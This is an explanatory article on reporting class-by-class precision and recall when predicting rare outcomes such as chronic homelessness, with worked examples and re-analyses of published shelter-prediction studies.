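# Precision and recall for rare outcomes in public services: reporting results class by class

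## Rare outcomes and the basic counts

Public bodies use statistical and machine-learning models to predict which of the people they deal with will need more help. A shelter system predicts who will still be in a shelter bed months from now. A child-protection agency that receives a report about a family estimates the chance that the child will later enter foster care. An employment service sorts newly registered job-seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, which is called profiling. These models are classifiers that assign each person to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will become chronically homeless" and "will not". The class the service most needs to identify is usually small, and this causes most of the difficulty in evaluating the models.

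The share of people who experience the outcome depends on the task. According to New York City's research brief *Predicting Homelessness For Better Prevention*, less than one percent of the low-income families in its sample stay in a shelter in any given year. Messier, John and Malik (2021), in *Predicting Chronic Homelessness*, followed 18,398 people who were new to a large shelter in Calgary, 1,549 of whom (8.4%) became chronically homeless. VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness*, built a model for the city of London, Ontario, from 109,575 records, each a snapshot of one client on one date. In 6.56% of the records, the client was chronically homeless six months later. Other projects try to predict homelessness earlier. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*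 (2026) uses health records, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a county's models that predict which tenants facing eviction will need homelessness services within 12 months.

These outcomes are rare because services watch a wide population to find the few who will fare worst, and most people in difficulty get out of it. *A Rule Search Framework for the Early Identification of Chronic Emergency Homeless Shelter Clients* (John and Messier, 2022) notes that over 80% of first-time shelter clients typically leave after a short time with very little help. Fraud detection and the diagnosis of rare diseases have the same imbalance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to do well on groups with plentiful data and worse on groups with little data, which are often the groups that matter more.

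### Chronic, episodic and transitional homelessness

Chronic homelessness is a good running example because governments have defined it in writing and shelters hold the records needed to check it. Housing, Infrastructure and Communities Canada's *Homelessness data snapshot* (2025) gives the Canadian federal definition, which covers people who are currently homeless and meet at least one of two criteria: they have been homeless for at least 180 days over the past year, or they have had recurrent spells of homelessness over the past three years totalling at least 18 months (546 days). The 180 days need not be consecutive. Infrastructure Canada's *Reaching Home directives*, the rules of the federal homelessness programme, count nights in emergency shelters, nights outdoors, stays on other people's couches and short-term rentals without security of tenure. Time in transitional housing, hospital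 or prison does not count.

The US definition is narrower. *§ 578.3 Definitions*, in the federal regulations (eCFR), requires a chronically homeless person to have a disability and to have been living in a shelter, a safe haven (a small facility for people with severe mental illness) or a place not meant for habitation. They must have lived this way for 12 months continuously, or on at least four occasions in three years that total 12 months. So someone new to homelessness who has spent 200 of the past 365 nights in a shelter counts as chronically homeless in Toronto but not in Buffalo.

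The contrast with episodic and transitional homelessness goes back to *Applying Cluster Analysis to Test a Typology of Homelessness* (Kuhn and Culhane, 1998). The study used shelter records for 73,263 single adults in New York and counted each person's days in shelter and separate episodes over the three years from their first entry. A new episode began only after a gap of 30 days. A clustering algorithm then sorted people into three groups by those two counts.

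| Type | Share of clients | Average episodes | Average days in shelter | Share of all shelter days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 81.0% | 1.4 | 58 | 35.1% |
| Episodic | 9.1% | 4.9 | 264 | 18.1% |
| Chronic | 9.8% | 2.3 | 638 | 46.9% |

Transitionally homeless people typically have one fairly short shelter stay and do not return. Episodically homeless people go in and out of shelters repeatedly, often spending the time between stays in hospital, in jail or on the street. Chronically homeless people have few but very long episodes, and this tenth of the clients used nearly half of the bed-nights. Philadelphia's records showed much the same pattern. Kuhn and Culhane set the algorithm to form three groups because earlier research had described three. Their result therefore shows that the division is stable, but not whether four groups would have fitted better.

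Official categories do not follow these clusters exactly. Canada used to define episodic homelessness separately, as three or more episodes in the past year (Hunter, 2022, *The impact of the shift to a broader understanding of chronic homelessness*). The three-year criterion in the current definition of chronic homelessness probably includes some people whom the older rules called episodic.

How rare chronic homelessness is depends on the records used. Hunter reports that, under the older definition, chronically homeless people made up 3% of people in a year's shelter data and 40% of those in shelters on a single night. In a national survey in 2024, 83% of respondents met the current definition. Housing, Infrastructure and Communities Canada's *Everyone Counts 2024 Highlights Report Part 2* (2025) explains that a one-night count misses most of the people who are homeless only briefly during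 the year. A model for early identification has to score everyone who enters a shelter, and chronic homelessness is rare in that group.

### Why services want to know early

A shelter that waits for a client to meet the definition of chronic homelessness waits at least six months, and up to a year under some definitions. John and Messier note that conditions in most emergency shelters can damage the health of people who are already vulnerable. Jonathan Rivard, who managed homeless prevention for London, Ontario, said the city would like to know within a week or two of someone's arrival (Wray, 2020, *‘Explainable AI’ predicts homelessness in Ontario city*).

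Long-term shelter users also fare worse later. In Housing, Infrastructure and Communities Canada's *Homelessness data snapshot* (2025) on people leaving shelters, 55.6% of chronic users left and stayed away for the following year, compared with 70.2% of other users. Among those who left, shelters recorded 1.2% of the chronic group as deceased, compared with 0.3% of the rest. These figures do not show how much of the gap long stays cause, because the chronic group is older and sicker to begin with.

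The usual remedy for chronic shelter use is Housing First, which places people in permanent housing without preconditions. There is not enough supportive housing for everyone, and most newcomers would leave shelter without it, so there is interest in predicting who will need it. John and Messier searched the Calgary records for simple rules that staff could apply at monthly housing meetings. Their rules cut the median time to identify a client at risk of chronic shelter use from 297 days to 162.

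### The confusion matrix

A model usually gives each person a score, and the service flags everyone whose score lies above a cut-off. Suppose a shelter system scores 1,000 clients and flags 40 of them. Later it turns out that 50 of the 1,000 became chronically homeless, and that 30 of those 50 were among the people flagged. Every client then falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
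|---|---|---|---|
| Became chronic | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 50 |
| Did not become chronic | 10 (false positives, or false alarms) | 940 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

This table is called a confusion matrix. "Positive" refers to the rare class, here chronic homelessness, not to a good outcome. Some authors put the true classes in the columns instead of the rows, so it helps to check whether the row totals count true or predicted classes before computing anything.

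The usual scores all come from these four counts, abbreviated below as TP, FP, FN and TN.

| Score | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Number of test cases that truly belong to the class | TP + FN | 50 |
| Prevalence | Share of people in the data who truly belong to the class | (TP + FN) / all | 0.05 |
| Precision | Of the people the model puts in the class, the share who belong there | TP / (TP + FP) | 30/40 = 0.75 |
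| Recall | Of the people who belong to the class, the share the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | Of the people outside the class, the share the model wrongly puts in it | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/950 ≈ 0.01 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R) | 2PR / (P + R) | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | Share of all people the model classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 970/1,000 = 0.97 |

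Precision and recall have the same numerator, the 30 people correctly flagged. Precision divides it by the number of people flagged, and recall divides it by the number of people in need. Medical papers call precision the positive predictive value. Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model with precision 0.90 and recall 0.10 has a plain average of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match a service's priorities. When training the London model, VanBerlo and colleagues used a version of F1 that gave recall extra weight.

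When the class is rare, the false positive rate can be low even when many of the people flagged are false alarms, because its denominator is the large group of people outside the class. One of the Calgary models, a logistic regression, wrongly flagged 270 of the 16,849 people who never became chronic, a rate of 1.6%. The model flagged only 760 people in all, so more than a third of them were false alarms.

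The other figures are less reliable when support is low. With 50 chronic clients in the test data, finding one more raises recall by 0.02; with five, it would raise recall by 0.20. The unit being counted also matters. The London records are client-dates, so one person can account for several of them.

All these scores except accuracy describe one class at a time. If the 950 people who did not become chronic are the class of interest, precision is 940/960, or 0.98, and recall is 940/950, or 0.99. The model scores almost perfectly on this class, yet it misses two in five of the people it was built to find. An average over the two classes can be close to either class's scores, depending on how it weights them.

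### The rule that flags nobody

A rule that flags no one gets all 950 non-chronic clients right and all 50 chronic clients wrong, for an accuracy of 0.95. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because the number of flagged clients, the denominator, is zero. The model, which found 30 chronic clients, is only two percentage points more accurate than this rule.

Real evaluations have the same problem. Messier and colleagues calculate that a rule that flags nobody would be 91.6% accurate on the Calgary data, so they don't compare their algorithms on accuracy. Their logistic regression was 92.8% accurate but missed 1,059 of the 1,549 people who became chronic.

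Wray's article on the London model reported that it could predict chronic homelessness with 93 percent accuracy. In the London records, 6.56% of cases are positive, so a model that flagged nobody would be 93.4% accurate. The London model was far better than that comparison suggests. Across repeated tests on held-out data, its mean recall was 0.921 and its mean precision was 0.651, which a reader could not learn from the accuracy figure.

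### What a miss and a false alarm mean

A client the model misses gets no early offer. The 20 missed clients in the example stay in the shelter until a worker notices them or they have stayed enough nights to qualify as chronic. Messier and colleagues think such models are mainly useful for spotting clients who do not engage with staff and may be overlooked in a busy shelter, and a miss leaves these clients in the same position as before.

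Over the months after receiving the flagged list of 40 names, the caseworker will learn that ten of those people did not need the referral, but the list does not identify the 20 others who should have been on it. Staff can therefore form a fair impression of a model's precision from daily work, but measuring recall requires following up everyone, including the people the model did not flag.

Messier and colleagues recommend that a flag lead to a full consultation with a case manager, never straight to a housing placement, so each false alarm uses up an appointment. In the New York brief, reaching half of the adults who applied to family shelter in 2014 would have required contacting 94,625 people, of whom 20,807 did apply. If a false alarm leads to a placement, someone else may wait longer for a home.

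Some false alarms are also closer to being correct than others. Messier and colleagues give the case of a person with 179 days of homelessness in a year, one short of the Canadian criterion. Flagging that person counts as the same error as flagging someone who was homeless for a single night, though the first person is plainly a good candidate for help.

In shelter work, avoiding misses tends to take priority over avoiding false alarms, and the London team said it considered misses more harmful. That judgement does not automatically apply to other services. A wrongly flagged shelter client gets a conversation about housing, but a wrongly flagged family may face a child-protection investigation, which can itself do harm.

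## How overall scores hide a class the model misses

When a model sorts people into more than two classes, each class has its own precision and recall. Authors usually average these figures to keep their tables short, and the kind of average they choose determines how much the rare class counts.

An invented test set has 10,000 shelter users, of whom 8,000 turn out to be transitional, 1,500 episodic and 500 chronic. Models A and B both assign each person to one of these three classes.

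| True class | A: transitional | A: episodic | A: chronic | B: transitional | B: episodic | B: chronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional (8,000) | 7,800 | 180 | 20 | 7,560 | 340 | 100 |
| Episodic (1,500) | 550 | 930 | 20 | 400 | 950 | 150 |
| Chronic (500) | 150 | 250 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 320 |
| Everyone the model puts there | 8,500 | 1,360 | 140 | 8,020 | 1,410 | 570 |

Both models classify 8,830 people correctly, so both have an accuracy of 0.883. Calling everyone transitional, the three-class version of the rule that flags nobody, would score 0.80. But A finds only 100 of the 500 chronic users, while B finds 320. Compared with A, B classifies 220 more chronic users and 20 more episodic users correctly, but 240 fewer transitional users. These differences cancel out because accuracy counts every correct classification equally, whatever the class.

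| Class | Support | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 8,000 | 0.918 | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| Episodic | 1,500 | 0.684 | 0.620 | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.633 | 0.653 |
| Chronic | 500 | 0.714 | 0.200 | 0.313 | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.598 |

B is not better in every cell. When A calls someone chronic it is right 71% of the time, against 56% for B. Still, a shelter that wants to find chronic users early would want to know about the gap between 0.20 and 0.64. The usual averages show that gap to very different degrees:

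| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Weighted precision | 0.872 | 0.883 |
| Weighted recall | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| Macro precision | 0.772 | 0.726 |
| Macro recall | 0.598 | 0.739 |
| Macro F1 (mean of the class F1s) | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Macro F1 (from macro precision and macro recall) | 0.674 | 0.733 |
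| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.618 | 0.650 |

### Micro averages and weighted recall repeat the accuracy

A micro average pools the counts over all classes before dividing. When each person has one true class and one predicted class, micro precision and micro recall always equal accuracy. Model A, for example, misclassifies 1,170 people, and each of them is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class. The pooled false positives and false negatives therefore each total 1,170, so micro precision and micro recall are both 8,830 / (8,830 + 1,170) = 0.883.

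For the general case, let N be the number of people, TPᵢ the number the model correctly puts in class i, Sᵢ the support of class i, and Qᵢ the number of people the model puts in class i, rightly or wrongly. Everyone has exactly one true class, so the Sᵢ add up to N. Everyone gets exactly one prediction, so the Qᵢ add up to N too. Then:

- micro precision = ΣTPᵢ / ΣQᵢ = ΣTPᵢ / N = accuracy
- micro recall = ΣTPᵢ / ΣSᵢ = ΣTPᵢ / N = accuracy
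- micro F1 is the harmonic mean of two equal numbers, which is that same number.

Opitz (2024) gives the same proof in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Weighted recall also reduces to accuracy. It multiplies each class's recall, TPᵢ / Sᵢ, by the class's share of the test set, Sᵢ / N, and sums the results. Sᵢ cancels, leaving ΣTPᵢ / N, which is accuracy.

A results table that lists accuracy 0.883 and recall 0.883 reports the same result twice. A manager may misread the recall figure as meaning that the model finds 88% of the people in need.

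The identities fail if a person can have several labels at once, such as a need for housing and a need for addiction treatment, or if the average leaves out a class. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why only Micro-F1?*, point out that researchers who classify relationships between things named in a text usually give no credit for correct "no relation" predictions, so their micro F1 differs from accuracy. Leaving out a class also helps here. Pooling only the episodic and chronic classes gives A a micro recall of 0.515 and a micro F1 of 0.589, against 0.635 and 0.638 for B. These scores distinguish the two models, but episodic users still dominate the pool because they outnumber chronic users three to one.

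### Where the chronic class goes in a weighted average

Model A's weighted recall of 0.883 is a sum with one term per class:

| Class | Weight | Recall | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 0.80 | 0.975 | 0.780 |
| Episodic | 0.15 | 0.620 | 0.093 |
| Chronic | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.883 |

Chronic recall contributes 0.010 to the total. That contribution can range only from zero, if the model finds no chronic cases, to 0.050, if it finds them all, so a change in chronic recall can't move the total by more than 0.05. A change of three percentage points in transitional recall moves the total by 0.024, which is more than the 0.022 that comes from the whole difference in chronic recall between A and B.

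Weighted precision hides the missed chronic users less obviously, because they do count as errors in the precision of other classes. Of the 400 that A misses, it labels 150 transitional, where they are under 2% of the 8,500 people with that label and barely lower its precision. It labels the other 250 episodic, where they are 18% of 1,360 people, but that class has a weight of only 0.15. Chronic precision is a respectable 0.714, because A rarely uses that label. Weighted precision is therefore 0.872, even though A misses four in five chronic users.

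Weighted F1 does slightly better than weighted recall because chronic F1 is one of its terms, but it still differs by only 0.013 between A and B. Opitz also shows that an additional error can raise a model's weighted F1, and finds no clear reason to prefer the score to plain accuracy.

### What macro averages fix, and what they leave

A macro average is the plain mean of the class scores, so chronic users count for a third of the total instead of a twentieth. Macro recall is 0.598 for A and 0.739 for B, a large gap. The baseline for macro recall is one divided by the number of classes, here 0.333. This is the expected score for assigning classes at random, in any proportions, and also the score for labeling everyone transitional.

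Macro precision, however, reverses the ranking, with 0.772 for A and 0.726 for B. A model tends to have higher precision on a class when it predicts that class only for its surest cases, and macro averaging increases the effect by giving the rare class the same weight as the others. A paper that reported only macro precision would make A look like the better model, and the word "macro" would suggest that the class imbalance had been accounted for.

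Even macro recall is a mean, so a high score in one class can offset a low score in another. Model A's macro recall of 0.598 is close to its episodic recall of 0.62 but three times its chronic recall. If a model has macro recall M over n classes, the recall of its weakest class can be as low as nM − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. With three classes, a model can miss every chronic user and still have a macro recall of up to 0.667. With nine classes, it can miss every member of one class and still reach 0.889. Model B's macro recall of 0.739 guarantees only that its recall is at least about 0.22 in every class.

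Published rankings have the same problem. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which teams classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the organisers ranked the teams by macro recall. Two systems tied for first with 0.681. One had recalls of 0.878, 0.514 and 0.652 on the three classes. The fifth-place system had 0.698, 0.640 and 0.668, so its lowest recall was much higher, and it had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Anyone who needed dependable results on all three classes could reasonably have chosen it.

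One remedy is to replace the plain mean of the recalls with their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n recalls. A weak class lowers the geometric mean much more than the plain mean, and a class with zero recall makes it zero. On the shelter data, the geometric mean is 0.494 for A and 0.726 for B. The reader still can't tell from this score which class was neglected.

Macro averages also become unstable when a class has very few test cases. Harbecke and colleagues compared two language models on a relation-classification dataset with 18 scored classes. The first model scored slightly higher than the second on micro F1 (89.1 to 88.4) but lower on macro F1 (82.7 to 87.8). One class had a single test case, which could shift macro F1 by more than five points, about the size of the gap. On their other dataset, two models scored 71.5 and 72.5 on micro F1 but 43.1 and 60.3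 on macro F1, a difference that a single case could not explain. They recommend reporting several weightings, including some between micro and macro. One of these weights each class by its number of test cases raised to the power of three quarters, which would raise the weight of the chronic class in the shelter data from 5% to about 9%.

### Two formulas called macro F1

The table above has two rows for macro F1 because researchers use the name for two calculations. The first computes F1 for each class and takes the plain mean:

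(0.945 + 0.650 + 0.313) / 3 = 0.636 for model A.

The second averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results:

2 × 0.772 × 0.598 / (0.772 + 0.598) = 0.674 for model A.

For model B the two formulas agree to within 0.001. The gap for A comes from the chronic class. The first formula pairs A's chronic precision of 0.714 with its chronic recall of 0.200, and the harmonic mean of the two is low. The second formula pools precision across classes, so the chronic precision is multiplied by the recall of every class, including the high recall for transitional users.

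*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the second formula never gives the lower score, and that the two agree only when precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5. In the paper's most extreme example, a two-class model that gets 200 cases right and 10,000 wrong, with all the errors in the same direction, scores 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. In its simulation of random guessing on two-class data split 95 to 5, the highest scores among 1,000 runs were about 0.41 by the first formula and 0.56 by the second, so a reported "macro F1" of 0.56 on a rare outcome could come from random guessing.

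The formulas can also disagree about which model is better. Suppose model C sorts the same 10,000 shelter users as follows:

| True class | C: transitional | C: episodic | C: chronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 7,440 | 410 | 150 |
| Episodic | 430 | 930 | 140 |
| Chronic | 130 | 160 | 210 |

C assigns exactly as many people to each class as belong there, so its precision equals its recall in every class (0.93, 0.62 and 0.42), and both formulas give it 0.657. A scores 0.636 by the first formula and 0.674 by the second, so only the second ranks it above C. A applies the chronic label sparingly, which raises its macro precision. In the second formula, this offsets the chronic users A misses, even though C finds more than twice as many of them.

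Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula, the mean of the class F1s, and ask authors to at least state which one they used. Opitz read the overview papers of 42 classification contests from five years of SemEval, an annual language-technology competition, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for the chosen score. One team later complained that it had developed its system using one macro F1 formula, not knowing that the organisers scored entries with the other.

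### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Balanced accuracy is usually another name for macro recall. In a two-class task, it is the mean of the recall for the rare class and the recall for everyone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 shelter clients, the recalls are 0.60 and 0.99, so balanced accuracy is 0.79, while flagging nobody gives 0.50. Opitz interprets balanced accuracy as the accuracy the model would have if every class were the same size. It therefore stays the same when the mix of classes changes, provided the recall for each class does not change, whereas precision can still change. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness as macro recall, since two recalls of 0.79 would give the same score.

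The Matthews correlation coefficient, often shortened to MCC, measures how far the predictions agree with the true classes beyond what chance would produce. Write pᵢ for the share of people who belong to class i and qᵢ for the share the model puts there. Chance agreement is then Σpᵢqᵢ, and

MCC = (accuracy − Σpᵢqᵢ) / √[(1 − Σpᵢ²)(1 − Σqᵢ²)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for random guessing, whatever the class sizes, so a weak model is much less likely to get a high MCC than a high accuracy. Model A has a chance agreement of 0.701 and an MCC of 0.618, while Model B has 0.666 and 0.650. MCC ranks the models correctly, but the difference of 0.03 barely reflects that Model B finds three times as many chronic users. As with weighted F1, an extra error can sometimes raise the score. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure with a simpler denominator,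 is 0.609 for Model A and 0.650 for Model B.

### Reading a table that does not name its average

Authors often report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 without saying how they averaged the scores across classes. Readers can use the identities and a calculator to narrow down the averaging method.

| Pattern in the printed scores | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy | Micro averages |
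| Recall equals accuracy, precision differs | Weighted averages |
| Recall differs from accuracy, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall | One class's scores, or macro averages with the second F1 formula |
| Recall differs from accuracy, and F1 is below that harmonic mean | Macro averages with the first F1 formula |

If the printed recall differs from the accuracy by more than rounding, and both describe the same predictions, the recall cannot be a micro or weighted average over all the classes. The other patterns are only clues. Model B's weighted precision also rounds to 0.883, so its weighted scores would look like micro averages in this table, although the mistake would do no harm because both averages follow the common class. Averaging over several test runs can push F1 a little below the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall, even for a single class.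 If F1 is clearly above that harmonic mean, no single set of weights can have produced all three numbers, and the table probably mixes averages or contains an error.

### The REPLETE study

*Predictive Modeling of Homeless Service Assignment* (Rahman and Chelmis, 2025) contains a real table to practise on. The study used 18,817 records of 6,011 chronically homeless people in New York State's Capital Region, from 2012 to 2018, to predict which service a person will be assigned to next. The classes are nine kinds of service, including emergency shelter, day shelter and transitional housing.

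The REPLETE model first turns each service into a short list of numbers, learned from when people use the service, which services tend to follow one another, and the histories of similar people. A small neural network then predicts the next service from the person's last three services and personal details such as income and health. The model was trained on a random 70% of the sequences and tested on the rest. The first four columns of scores below come from the study, and the last is the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall.

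| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE (earlier model by the same group) | 0.530 | 0.188 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Logistic regression | 0.691 | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.420 | 0.425 |
| PREVISE (earlier model by the same group) | 0.745 | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.435 | 0.472 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.802 | 0.496 | 0.590 | 0.513 | 0.539 |
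| REPLETE | 0.832 | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.567 | 0.574 |

Rahman and Chelmis do not say which type of average they report. It cannot be micro or weighted, because recall would then match accuracy, and REPLETE's recall is 0.539 while its accuracy is 0.832. F1 is below the harmonic mean of precision and recall in all five rows and in the study's four other rows, which suggests macro averages, with F1 computed for each service and then averaged.

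If that is right, at least one service must have a recall of 0.832 or higher, because accuracy is the support-weighted mean of the nine recalls. The plain mean of the nine is 0.539, so they add up to 4.85, and the other eight services have an average recall of 0.50 at most. Some may be well above that and some close to zero, but the averages don't show which.

The choice of score also affects which model looks better. PREVISE is more accurate than logistic regression (0.745 to 0.691), but its recall is slightly lower. REPLETE beats the LSTM on all four scores, but in the study's own tests the differences are significant at the usual 5% level only for accuracy and F1, not for recall (p = 0.064) or precision (p = 0.082). When Rahman and Chelmis varied how many past services the model was given, three gave the best accuracy and F1, while six gave a slightly higher recall of 0.548, with an accuracy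 of 0.811.

One ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a model to see what each contributes, kept only the features that describe how pairs of past services relate. This version had an accuracy of 0.614 and a mean F1 of 0.144 across the nine services. The accuracy is well above TRACE's 0.530 and would look passable on its own. Accuracy is a weighted mean of the class F1s, because each class's F1 is 2TPᵢ / (Sᵢ + Qᵢ), and weighting it by (Sᵢ + Qᵢ) / 2N gives ΣTPᵢ / N. So at least one service has an F1 of 0.614 or more. The nine F1s add up to about 1.30, which leaves an average below 0.09 for the other eight. This version of the model must have been nearly useless for most of the services.

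Neither the main text nor the appendix of the extended version has a table of precision and recall by service. The appendix has plots for each service, but they show fairness ratios across gender, ethnicity and race. One of these ratios, equal opportunity, is the model's recall for one group divided by its recall for everyone else. If the model identified 10% of the women and 10% of the men who received a service, that service would have a perfect ratio of 1.

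From these plots, Rahman and Chelmis conclude that REPLETE limits bias for frequent services such as emergency shelter and day shelter, for most of the groups they examined, "but not as much for lower-frequency services", naming transitional housing and homelessness prevention. They add that PREVISE fails to predict some services at all for people in certain groups. It remains unknown how many of the people who went on to transitional housing were identified by REPLETE.

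The group had noticed the problem before. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Prediction of Transitions within the Homelessness System* (Rahman, Zois and Chelmis), which introduced PREVISE, describes leaving the system and the high-frequency services as the "most probable, but least actionable" predictions. *Modeling and Predicting Individual Transitions within the Homelessness System* (Rahman and Chelmis), an extended account of TRACE, measures recall for each kind of service as well as the mean. This breakdown revealed the weakness of two simple comparison methods that had seemed to do well. Both predicted emergency shelter about 80% of the time, although it made up half of the true answers. A third method always predicted the most common service, and Rahman and Chelmis called its predictions "meaningless".

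## Defining the rare class and the test data

Every score so far depends on knowing each person's true class. Analysts must first determine that class from records that start and stop on arbitrary dates and leave some people out. Their choices can change recall and precision as much as changing the model does.

### The definition and the look-ahead window

In *The Best Thresholds for Rapid Identification of Episodic and Chronic Homeless Shelter Use*, Messier, Tutty and John (2021) applied several rules for long-term shelter use to the 18,398 Calgary newcomers mentioned earlier.

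| Rule | People who meet it | Share | Average shelter stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering on stays and episodes | 539 | 2.9% | 1,273 |
| Canadian federal definition | 1,549 | 8.4% | 703 |
| 81 stays within 90 days | 1,815 | 9.9% | 601 |
| Alberta definition | 2,443 | 13.3% | 439 |

Alberta's rule covers people with either a continuous year of homelessness or four episodes in three years, so it includes people who sleep in the shelter only now and then. The paper proposes the 81-stay rule to find people sooner. The largest group is more than four times the size of the smallest, and its members use shelters quite differently. A model built for one of these labels would score badly if tested on another, even if it predicted its original label well.

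Even one government department uses more than one rule. In its shelter figures for 2024, Housing, Infrastructure and Communities Canada replaces the federal definition's 546-day criterion with a shelter stay in each of the last three years, which a person could meet with three nights. By this rule, 30.2% of the year's shelter users were chronically homeless. *Labor Market Impact on Homelessness* (2025) uses a very similar pair of criteria and reports 12.7% among Canadians who first used a shelter in 2014. Much of the gap probably comes from the denominator, since the first figure includes everyone already in the system and the second only first-time users. Readers need to know both the rule and the population to interpret a prevalence.

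The look-ahead window is the period in which the outcome has to occur. More people have the outcome within a longer window, so the class becomes less rare and precision tends to rise. In *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*, extending the window from 3 to 12 months raised prevalence from 0.32% to 1.19% and precision among the top 1% of scores from about 4% to about 13%.

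A second window covers the history the model may use. Taib, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Equitable Access to AI in Housing and Homelessness System of Care*, sorted Calgary shelter users into transitional, episodic and chronic classes using the first 60, 90 or 120 days of their records. The true classes came from clustering people by their first 548, 730 or 913 days of records. (The paper's table swaps the headings of the two windows, as its text makes clear.) In one set of runs with 548-day labels, increasing the history from 60 to 120 days raised precision from 0.530 to 0.622 and recall from 0.634 to 0.729. With 120 days of history, lengthening the label period to 913 days lowered them to 0.560 and 0.658.

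Part of that pattern comes from the design. The 120 days of history fall within the label period, so the model's input already covers 22% of a 548-day period but only 13% of a 913-day one. The larger this share, the more the model's output describes the past.

### The London, Ontario study

The 2020 study by VanBerlo and colleagues involves nearly all of these choices. The city's shelters and related services share a database, which held about four years of records for 6,521 clients. The team turned these into 109,575 person-months, with one row per client per 30 days, or about 17 rows per client. Each row holds the client's use of shelters and other services in each of the last six 30-day periods, along with facts that change more slowly, such as age, income, health conditions and running totals of service use.

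A row is positive if, six months after its date, the client has at least 180 shelter stays in the preceding 365 days. The paper describes this as "becoming or continuing to be" chronically homeless. Roughly 7,200 rows (6.56%) are positive, and a client who remains chronically homeless for a year contributes about twelve of them.

The main model is a neural network in two parts. The first part processes the six-step sequence of service use, and the second combines that output with the facts that change more slowly. The model flags a client when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. For testing, the team held out the most recent 30-day step, used the step before it to decide when to stop training, and trained on everything earlier. The team then dropped the latest step and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all, so that every test step came after its training data.

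The team also trained models on static features only, without the month-by-month sequence. The data for these models had one row per client, and the ten test sets consisted of held-out clients. The table gives the mean results. ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of the class above a random non-member.

| Features | Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
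| Monthly and static | Main model | 0.921 | 0.651 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Monthly and static | Logistic regression | 0.932 | 0.617 | 0.967 | 0.989 |
| Monthly and static | Random forest | 0.740 | 0.872 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Static only | Neural network | 0.897 | 0.363 | 0.922 | 0.965 |
| Static only | Logistic regression | 0.806 | 0.389 | 0.932 | 0.950 |
| Static only | Random forest | 0.170 | 0.608 | 0.957 | 0.956 |

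In the last row, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) reached an accuracy of 0.957 and a ROC AUC of 0.956 but missed 83% of the people it was meant to find. Its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 0.934 from flagging nobody, because that figure was calculated on person-months, while the forest's test sets had one row per client and a different prevalence.

The paper does not print that prevalence, but a reader can recover it. A model's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, so with prevalence π, recall r and precision p:

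1 − accuracy = π(1 − r) + πr(1 − p)/p

The prevalence π calculated from the forest's scores is about 0.046, or about 300 positives among the 6,521 clients, and the other two static models give nearly the same figure. The forest found about 50 of the positives. Flagging nobody would give an accuracy of about 0.954, only 0.003 below the forest's. The same calculation for the monthly models gives a prevalence of about 5% in the ten test months, so flagging nobody would give an accuracy of about 0.95.

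VanBerlo and colleagues credit the monthly features for the main model's higher precision, 0.651 against 0.363 for the static neural network. The features probably helped, but the unit, the prevalence and the way of splitting the data also differed between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much.

The team then varied the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. A class-weighted version multiplies the penalty on rows from the rare class. The team's own loss was one minus a weighted F1 in which recall counts 4.5 times as much as precision.

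| Training loss | Recall | Precision | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 | 0.921 | 0.651 | 0.763 | 0.976 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 0.935 | 0.638 | 0.758 | 0.991 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.807 | 0.991 |

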